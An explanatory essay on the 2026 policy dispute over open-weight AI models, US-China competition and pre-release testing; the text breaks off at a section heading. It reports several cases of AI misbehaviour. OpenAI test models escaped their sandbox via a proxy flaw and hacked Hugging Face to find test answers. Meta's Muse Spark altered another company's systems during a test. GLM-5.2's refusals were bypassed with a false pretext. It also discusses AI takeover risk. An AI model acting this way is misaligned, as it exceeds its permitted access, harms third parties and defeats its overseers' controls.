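# Open-weight AI models, national competition and frontier risk: the policy arguments and their criticisms

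## What open-weight models are and how they became a dispute between nations

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. Developers of closed models, which include the best-known American products, keep the weights private and have users send requests to a service the developer controls. In 2026 the choice between the two became a matter of foreign policy. The strongest open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the best closed American models by months, and American companies were building products on them because they were cheap and worked well.

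### What a person with the weights can do

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Developers find them by training the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The finished weights are stored as a file. The file for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a list of roughly 120 billion numbers, and a copy works as well as the original.

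Anyone with the file can run the model, needing only some software and enough computing power. A hospital can keep it on its own machines so patient records never leave the building. A small company can fine-tune it (train it further on the company's own examples) to draft legal documents or handle a language the developer neglected. Researchers can look inside it and test it in ways a provider's service would not permit.

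The same access lets people remove the safeguards. A model learns to refuse requests through training, so more training on harmful examples can undo its refusals, and a filter that screens requests is separate software that the holder can leave out. In a report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November, the chairmen of two House committees put the computing cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so the worry is about the few who have both.

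The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it once others download it. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban an account, fix a flaw for every user at once or switch the model off. Anthropic had to take two of its closed Claude models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, when the US government put export controls on them, as Axios recounts in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Such an order could not remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down their copies, which stops casual users but does little to stop determined ones.

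Nobody in the dispute seriously denies that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restrictions, concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. This makes lawmakers' job harder, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

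### Closed, open-weight and open source

Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of openness. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models at all. At the next three levels, people can use a model through an app, through a programming interface, or through an interface that also lets them fine-tune it. The developer keeps the weights in all four cases, and people usually call all four closed. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights. A few projects also publish the training data and code, either with some limits on use or with none.

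Open-source models, as programmers use the term, are the most open. Their licences have very few conditions, and their developers publish enough material for others to see how the models were made. Most open-weight developers withhold their training data and training code, so users can alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Some also attach restrictive licence conditions, as Meta does with Llama, and the House chairmen report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

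Politicians and journalists often write "open source" for both. This matters because the industry letter appeals to the history of open-source software, where strangers found and fixed each other's mistakes by reading the code. The comparison holds well for copying and adapting models but less well for inspecting them, since nobody can read 120 billion numbers the way a programmer reads a page of code.

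### Distillation and marginal risk

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model (the "teacher") many questions, keeps the answers, and trains its own model (the "student") to give similar answers. This takes far less computing power than training from scratch, and developers commonly use it to make a smaller, cheaper version of a model.

Distillation causes disputes when the teacher model belongs to another developer. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Kratsios defends ordinary distillation and condemns the "large-scale, covert industrial" kind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's July statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers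 to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. If that is right, the lag between closed and open models depends partly on how well the developers of closed models guard their outputs.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. Suppose that 10 in 100 amateurs could carry out some attack using search engines and existing models, and that 12 in 100 could after a new model is released. The marginal risk is the additional 2 in 100, so citing all 12 would overstate the release's effect.

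One weakness of measuring marginal risk, as Bengio and colleagues point out, is that small increments add up. If the total risk starts at 10 and ten successive releases each add 2, each release looks tolerable compared with the one before, but the total rises to 30. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. A closed model of equal ability lowers the marginal risk of an open one only to the extent that attackers can get past the closed model's safeguards.

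### From DeepSeek R1 to the House report

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. By August, one of Alibaba's Qwen models was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. That month OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models.

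According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, some administration officials had already proposed several ways of blocking or discouraging Chinese models during 2025, but colleagues who worried about harming innovation stopped all of them. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) records that two House committees opened an investigation in April 2026 into American companies that build on Chinese models.

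In June Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Commerce Department's Entity List (foreign organisations with which trade in controlled items needs a licence), released GLM-5.2. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called a "shock debut" because it came close to the American frontier. On 20 July, reports emerged that the Trump administration might ban advanced Chinese models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) points out that the industry had reason to take the threat seriously after the export controls on Anthropic's models.

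The industry letter followed on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, joined over the weekend, and Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Amodei explained why in a statement on 27 July, in which he rejected any ban on open-weight models and asked for safety testing and tighter control of chips. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

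The administration backed away from a ban, at least for a time. Senior officials considered sanctions and trade bans, then turned to making American models more competitive after an outcry from Silicon Valley, according to a New York Times account cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. The framework excludes open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

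That exemption is strange on safety grounds, because it leaves out the models that nobody could repair or withdraw after release, while the government asks to test those that a developer still could. The exemption may not last. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report in Chinese, says that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply. Outsiders cannot check the wording, because the White House had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September.

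Meanwhile, Congress worked on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, despite the threat of sanctions, the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation by 15 October. American businesses kept using the models. In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. OpenRouter is only a partial sample because it misses companies that run the weights on their own machines.

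On 18 November, Reuters reported that officials were considering requiring companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The requirement would cover Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Two days later, hours after President Trump returned from talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the House committees published their report, which compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' report makes 12 recommendations. At the start of December 2026, there was no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, and Reuters could not tell whether the disclosure plan was gaining support.

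### Two questions that divide the positions

The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether releasing the weights of a capable model adds serious danger. The second is whether a country should release more or restrict more when a rival catches up. An answer to one does not settle the other. The main positions on these questions are as follows.

- Anthropic, which wants testing before release, thinks that open weights potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, and would answer China's progress by restricting chips and mass distillation while leaving open models legal.
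- The signatories of the Nvidia letter grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", believe that openness may nonetheless be among the best routes to security, and want more release.
- Advocates of American leadership in open models start from the worry, which Williams (2026) sets out in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, that the American bet on frontier models is losing ground to a cheaper alternative, and they conclude that Americans should publish more, whatever they think of the danger.
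- The House chairmen see serious danger in capable Chinese weights, and want limits on their use in America together with more release of American ones.
- The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* locate the danger in the speed of frontier development, whether the weights are open or closed, and want countries to manage that speed together.
- The Chinese industry experts in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) put American scrutiny down to politics, and China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which points to more release.

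Amodei and the House chairmen both fear that capable open weights will help attackers, but they disagree about what to do. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Amodei replies that stopping American businesses from using a model does not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. They disagree partly because the chairmen also worry about dependence on a Chinese supplier and hidden flaws in the models, either of which can harm a company even if nobody misuses the model.

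The House chairmen and the letter's signatories disagree strongly about how much harm an open model could do, but both ask the government to help American developers get computing power. Kratsios agrees with the signatories on the value of open models and with Anthropic on covert distillation.

A signature does not settle where a company or person stands in the dispute. OpenAI signed the industry letter, but the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, sees the leading closed developers as a duopoly that wants the government to remove its competition. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to burden their rivals. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework.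 Amodei called for keeping American chips out of China one day before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with his name on it. But he has also written that limited cooperation with China may be possible, because China too has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

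## The case for testing and limits before the most capable weights are released

People who want testing or limits before a release mostly rely on one argument, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some models can help people cause harm on a mass scale, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems.
2. Safeguards that depend on controlling access, such as monitoring and account bans, stop working once the developer publishes the weights.
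3. Nobody can recall published weights.
4. So whoever decides on the release needs evidence about the danger beforehand.

Even the Nvidia letter concedes that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. It disputes the harm, arguing that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. The case for limits therefore depends mostly on the premise that a model could cause mass harm. Without that premise, the argument would apply equally to harmless models.

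### The irreversibility argument

A developer can release a model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. A developer that holds back a harmless model loses some months of benefit, but one that releases a dangerous model cannot undo the mistake.

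Whether testing before release justifies the delay depends on how likely and how large the harm is. Suppose a release would bring 10 units of benefit a month, with a 5% chance that the model enables a disaster causing 1,000 units of harm. A month of testing that catches four in five dangerous models would prevent 40 units of harm on average and forgo 10 units of benefit. If the chance of disaster were only 0.5%, the same testing would prevent 4 units of harm and still forgo 10 units of benefit. The testing has to come before release because developers can't recall published weights. If they could, they might publish first and withdraw the weights at the first sign of trouble.

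*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a fuller model, which compares four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the AI model behind controlled access came out best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse (harm by people who use whatever is easy to get) and in 38.2% of those with the most. These percentages are not probabilities and depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, but they show how much the harm premise affects the case for controlled access.

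Waiting also causes permanent losses, because defenders who go six months without a tool can't recover that time. And a developer gains little by waiting if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. Supporters of open weights also count it as a strength that no single company can decide who uses a model or how, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

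The evidence may never settle whether a model is safe. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. Zhang also notes that Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help some state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

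A testing rule needs a default for inconclusive results, and even people who agree that a release can't be undone disagree about what that default should be. The essay *Responsibility follows control* calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, but demands extraordinary evidence before anyone blocks one. Tse and colleagues lean towards restriction and would set a lower danger threshold for open weights than for closed models. I expect most real cases to fall between these positions.

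### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

Anthropic's 27 July statement is the best-known argument for restrictions, although Dario Amodei uses much of it to reject a ban on American companies using Chinese models. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

He worries about two separate threats. The main one is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind, but not the only one. The other is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models could make this second threat worse, whichever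 country they come from.

He thinks a ban on use by American businesses would address neither threat. An army does not need American customers for its models, and the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services. The ban would also not cover most attackers, because few of them are legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposes three measures instead. He would keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, mainly to stop its government from overtaking the United States. He would crack down on industrial-scale distillation, because it lets Chinese developers get more out of the chips they have. And he would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt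 under the industry proposals he praises. He adds that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective.

Amodei agrees with much of the industry letter, including its points on access, competition and customer control. But he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He writes that defence would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme.

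The limited evidence on this asymmetry tends to support Amodei's view. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Amodei presents the asymmetry as a concern that testing should settle. Testing can measure how much a model adds to an attacker's ability, but it is much less useful for judging how fast a country can make and distribute vaccines.

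### Brockman and the defenders' head start

Software is a more hopeful case for defenders, because they can sometimes fix a flaw within an hour of finding it. In the essay *The Defender's Window* (August 2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argues that defenders should use the time before attackers get equally capable models. He wrote it after a group of OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems by combining previously unknown flaws with leaked passwords and other credentials. He took the break-in as a preview of what a typical attacker will be able to do within months.

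Earlier in the year, OpenAI began releasing its models' cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Since then, Brockman writes, other companies have published open-weight models whose cyber capabilities are only a few months behind the frontier. Defenders' head start therefore lasts about as long as the lag between closed and open models. He tells organisations to give their security teams AI agents, check systems exposed to the internet first, work through their backlog of known flaws and share fixes. When he used OpenAI's model on his own simple website, it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour.

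Brockman expects the next open release to make the threat significantly worse. He never asks for limits on open weights, but people who want releases delayed could use his prediction to argue that a longer lag would allow more time for repairs.

How much a head start helps depends on two speeds. In Commey's model, selected defenders get access first and the public gets the weights after $\tau$ years. Defenders put protection in place at a rate of $\mu$ per year, and sophisticated attackers find a substitute model at a rate of $\lambda$ per year. The probability that defenders finish before either the attackers' substitute or the public release arrives is

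$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

If defenders need two years on average ($\mu=0.5$) and attackers need three months ($\lambda=4$), a one-year head start works about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would barely do better. The same formula gives about 72% for Commey's illustrative baseline, in which defenders take about five months, attackers take just over a year and the head start lasts 1.72 years.

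Brockman's advice is in effect a list of ways to raise $\mu$. It suits software much better than biology, where Amodei expects defence to take years. It also does little for defenders who are not on the trusted list. The programmer known as antirez complains that volunteer maintainers of open-source software who are outside these programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while attackers can train open-weight models to find them.

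### From testing to a halt

The mildest version of the restrictive position requires models to be tested but does not presume against releasing them. Amodei holds this position and says testing should show whether open models pose extra risk. OpenAI moved close to it in September, when it asked Congress to mandate testing and evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

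Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, is an independent supporter of testing. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he opposes banning open models as a class but would ban any model, open or closed, that fails its assessment. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this is no reason to exempt it from the tests. This seems right to me, since an undetected fault is harder to deal with once the weights are public.

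Others want developers to delay or stage the release. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation, and at Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. For models of middling risk they recommend starting with vetted researchers, approved users or a hosted service. Z.AI did something like this with GLM-5.3: security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. OpenAI had also delayed gpt-oss for extra testing in July 2025, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

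A stricter version keeps the weights closed above some level of capability. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release whenever the model crosses a "red line" for a danger such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They set a lower threshold for open weights, partly because one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, also rejects a simple choice between open and closed.

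Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the AI companies, sets a surprisingly high bar for withholding open-weight models in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. He starts from Covid's roughly 30 million deaths and assumes the models would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give only 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase nearer 0.3 points, or some chance of deadlier pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain.

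Even so, Greenblatt would not campaign against releasing such models, because he is more worried about AI taking control from humans, which he gives a roughly 30% chance. He thinks open weights reduce that risk by helping outside researchers study safety and by making the public more aware of AI. He expects releases to do more harm than good once models can significantly speed up AI research (perhaps 1.5 times faster progress in algorithms) or can survive and copy themselves without human help. The same is probably true of models that greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons.

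The most sweeping proposal is an international halt to frontier development, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for the tools to control the speed of development. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes nearest to a halt. It would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

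People can want frontier development to slow and still support open weights. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asks for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public because he thinks it would slow development. Greenblatt mentions that open models could do this by cutting the leading companies' profits and so reducing investment, though he considers this speculative.

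### Objections and replies

The companies that know most about the models also have the most to gain from where the threshold for blocking a release is set. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic circulated a draft bill on AI safety. It would have let the government block a launch that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic then said it would revise the bill.

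The usual reply is to take the decision away from companies. Antirez wants an international safety organisation that governments recognise, and the three main bills in Congress would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. But Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, warns in the Washington Examiner that mandatory testing leads to licensing (*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, 2026). This is a fair description of at least one of the three bills, the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release.

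A threshold based on capability alone can also lead to the wrong decision. Commey points out that two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for one of them. Tse and colleagues try to address this by also weighing who could misuse a model and how well society could cope. But this makes the rule depend on judgement, so developers will find it harder to predict.

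Oktenli also argues that test results for the original weights could be out of date within days, once users have modified the model. MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, which is true but does not make the test more informative. Tse and colleagues give a better answer, which is that testers should modify the model themselves before release, training it to do harm and measuring the most harm they can get it to do. This gives a better estimate of the danger, though someone may later find a method the testers missed.

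Another common objection is the cost to small developers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds Amodei's position defensible in principle but notes that a well-funded laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. An exemption for less capable models answers most of this objection, since anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it. The exemption does not help a small team that publishes a modified version of a frontier model, because the team may have spent very little and still have a highly capable model to test.

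The objection I find hardest to answer is that testing requirements constrain only those who obey the law. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, by Hall, reports that the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. Amodei uses similar reasoning to argue against a ban on business use, which is why he says testing must be global.

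MacCarthy compares the objection to the slogan that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them. The comparison is weak, because copying a file is much easier than making a gun. He argues more convincingly that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can apply to both. Because the largest models need a lot of computing power, restricting these services would hinder amateurs more than it would a state or a well-funded criminal group.

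MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies and servers remain a problem. He would make access to the American market conditional on passing the tests, and use that as leverage in talks with China. Z.AI has already helped write a rule for suspending dangerous releases, though no American law required it to. But the framework is voluntary, so a rival developer can ignore it.

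## The case that open weights improve security and spread power

People who defend open weights mostly accept that nobody can recall a published model. They deny that this makes it safer to keep capable models closed, and they give five separate reasons:

- Defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.
- Outside researchers can examine a model much more closely if they can download it.
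- When everyone relies on a few closed providers, one failure or one government order can hurt everyone at once.
- Organisations that run a model themselves keep control of their data and have more say over their costs.
- It is dangerous in itself for a few companies or governments to hold all the most capable AI.

Each reason can hold without the others. Someone who thinks open models help hackers more than defenders might still support open weights because they fear concentrated power more than hacking.

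### The letter of 24 July 2026

All five reasons appear in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter signed by Nvidia, Microsoft and eventually some 270 companies and organisations. Only two of its ten paragraphs deal with security, though *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, describes the letter as an "explicitly defensive security case". Most of the rest of the letter is about the economy, including American leadership in AI. The signatories argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, and that customers who hold the weights are harder to lock in to one supplier.

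The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but reject prohibition. They argue that attackers can also breach or misuse closed models, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

The letter's signatories ask the government to provide computing power for startups and researchers, along with shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits a product that a company can withdraw, but published weights cannot be withdrawn. The signatories name no level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back, so it is hard to tell which restrictions they would accept.

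Some defenders of openness want more regulation than others do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that anyone can copy weights as a file, as with encryption, whereas governments can trace centrifuges. It warns that closing access on its own would only move the security problem to places where governments can see less. Its proposals include hardware controls and legal liability for companies that distribute open models commercially.

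### Defenders' access and the Hugging Face breach

The argument about defenders predates the letter. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, when Meta's Llama 2 was among the best-known open models. The 25 authors, mostly from universities and nonprofits, judged that open models added little risk in one area of hacking, the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no malicious user who had done this with an open model. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. They also found that open image models added considerable risk, because people were using them to make sexual images of others without consent.

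The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 put the assumption about defenders in doubt. OpenAI (2026) was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had reduced their refusals and left off the usual filters. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a proxy server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers.

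Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The attacker then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. A monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts detected the intrusion.

The investigators first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to leading models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The team then switched to Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which it ran on the company's own machines. The team finished in hours what it says would usually take days, and this analysis kept the attack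 data and the credentials in it inside the company.

Some accounts of the case claim more than Hugging Face does. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were unavailable to the investigators, but Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a passage from Hugging Face's later report that names only Anthropic's. Headlines credited GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack, whereas Hugging Face credits it with analysing the logs after the monitoring system had already raised the alarm.

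The breach is good evidence that safeguards can block a legitimate defender who urgently needs help. Kapoor and colleagues had described the underlying difficulty two years earlier. Because searching for flaws isn't necessarily misuse, a provider has to tell honest users from hostile ones who send much the same requests. The case also shows that an open model can be useful in a serious investigation without being the best in the world.

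Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence for publishing weights, because the company needed a capable model that would do the work, and a closed provider could have supplied one. OpenAI later did so by adding the company to its trusted access programme. In AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), the financial analyst Shrenik Kothari recommends this kind of controlled access over removing the safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

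Defenders' need for access is a reason for developers to publish the weights only if providers can't vet every hospital, small company and volunteer programmer in time. It is plausible that they can't. The attack lasted about four days, and Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only afterwards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the breach, writes in an article for SANS, a security training institute, that "an exception process is not a fallback" and advises security teams to test a capable open-weight model before they need one.

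The breach provides almost no evidence about how often open weights help attackers, because the attackers were closed models running with reduced safeguards inside the company that built them. Criminals can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that people could get past GLM-5.2's refusals simply by claiming that they wanted to protect their company.

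Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, explains that before GLM-5.2, a hacker who wanted to use a leading model had to keep setting up fake accounts with its provider, whose logs might later expose the hacker's methods and targets. Now the hacker can run a comparable model on eight high-end Nvidia chips, with the same privacy that protected Hugging Face's credentials.

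Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian (2026), argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that cutting off access works only on a laboratory's own customers, and that the attackers Amodei worries about "were never customers". If Saxe is right, some of them were customers, which weakens this popular defence of openness. Saxe still wants defenders to have much wider access to AI, including to closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos, whose provider can watch for misuse. So a person can accept that defenders need better models and conclude that closed providers should give them more access.

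Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release depends on how quickly each puts the weights to use. In Commey's model, open release does best when defenders turn access into working protection sooner than skilled attackers turn it into attacks, and when one defender's work also helps others. Releasing weights with safeguards is the best policy in 26.8% of the combinations of assumptions when the assumed productivity of defenders is at the bottom of its range, and in 60.4% when it is at the top. We can't tell from one incident where in that range the real world lies. Measurements of what attackers can do with open models are more useful.

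### Inspection and the comparison with open-source software

Researchers who have a model's weights can test it more freely and can repeat an old result after the developer has retired the model from its service. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behaviour, including abusive speech that most closed models would have suppressed. They add that some research requires more than the weights, such as tracing the source of a model's biases, which also requires its training data.

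The letter's signatories go further, citing the history of open-source software to argue that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. But the most important part of the comparison with open-source software, how people fix mistakes, is also the weakest.

Outsiders can fix faults in open-source software more easily than faults in an open-weight model. If a program crashes whenever a file name is too long, a stranger can find the line that fails to check the length and send in a correction. The maintainers review it and publish a new version for users to install. If a model gives dangerous advice about a medicine when someone asks in Portuguese, no single line is at fault. A developer can train the model on better answers, but this changes many weights at once, and nobody can check the result by reading them. If two people fix two different faults, they also end up with two different models.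 Kapoor and colleagues described merging such models as a new direction for research.

Old copies are a further difficulty, because people can keep using them after a patch is released. Many people run outdated software too, but they usually have a reason to update it. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguishes harms that the person running a model wants to cause from harms that person wants to avoid. Patches work against accidents but do very little against deliberate misuse. A hospital that learns of a hidden flaw in its model will want the corrected version, while a criminal who learns that the new version refuses more requests will keep the old one.

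Defenders of openness make a good reply when they compare models with published hacking tools instead of ordinary programs. Metasploit is a free framework that security teams use to test their own systems by attacking them. Criminals can use such tools too, and nobody can recall them. These tools are a much closer match for open weights. In 2024, CISA reported a general consensus among security experts that publishing them has helped defenders more than it has hurt them, partly because attackers would often have obtained them anyway. But the consensus concerns hacking, so it does not address Amodei's worry about biology.

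The signatories can also point out that closed models are no easier to read, and that outsiders can't even try to read them. Some of what makes an AI system safe is ordinary code around the model, such as filters and monitoring tools, which outsiders can read and repair in the usual way. The Open Secure AI Alliance is working on this code, and Nvidia has contributed a framework for testing, tracing and auditing AI agents. The Linux Foundation announced in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that it was joining the alliance.

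CISA still considers weights insufficient for proper inspection without the training data, and suggests that developers train on public data or in a way that outsiders can verify.

### Single points of failure

In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, and every business that had built on the model lost access to it. This could not have happened with downloaded weights. Running a model locally also protects against network failures, and Brookings notes that it avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server, which matters for a self-driving car or a rescue drone.

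Kapoor and colleagues also warn of monoculture, in which many products share one weakness. They cite Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that put a huge number of computers at risk at once because so many used Intel or ARM processors. They expect open models to reduce this danger, since people customise them in different ways.

That argument is only partly convincing. A thousand products built on the same Qwen model may behave differently on the surface and still share a flaw from the original weights. Users who have the weights can do without the provider's service, but they still depend on the model. Krikorian addresses this better by advising developers to keep a second model ready so that they can switch easily.

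### Control of data and cost

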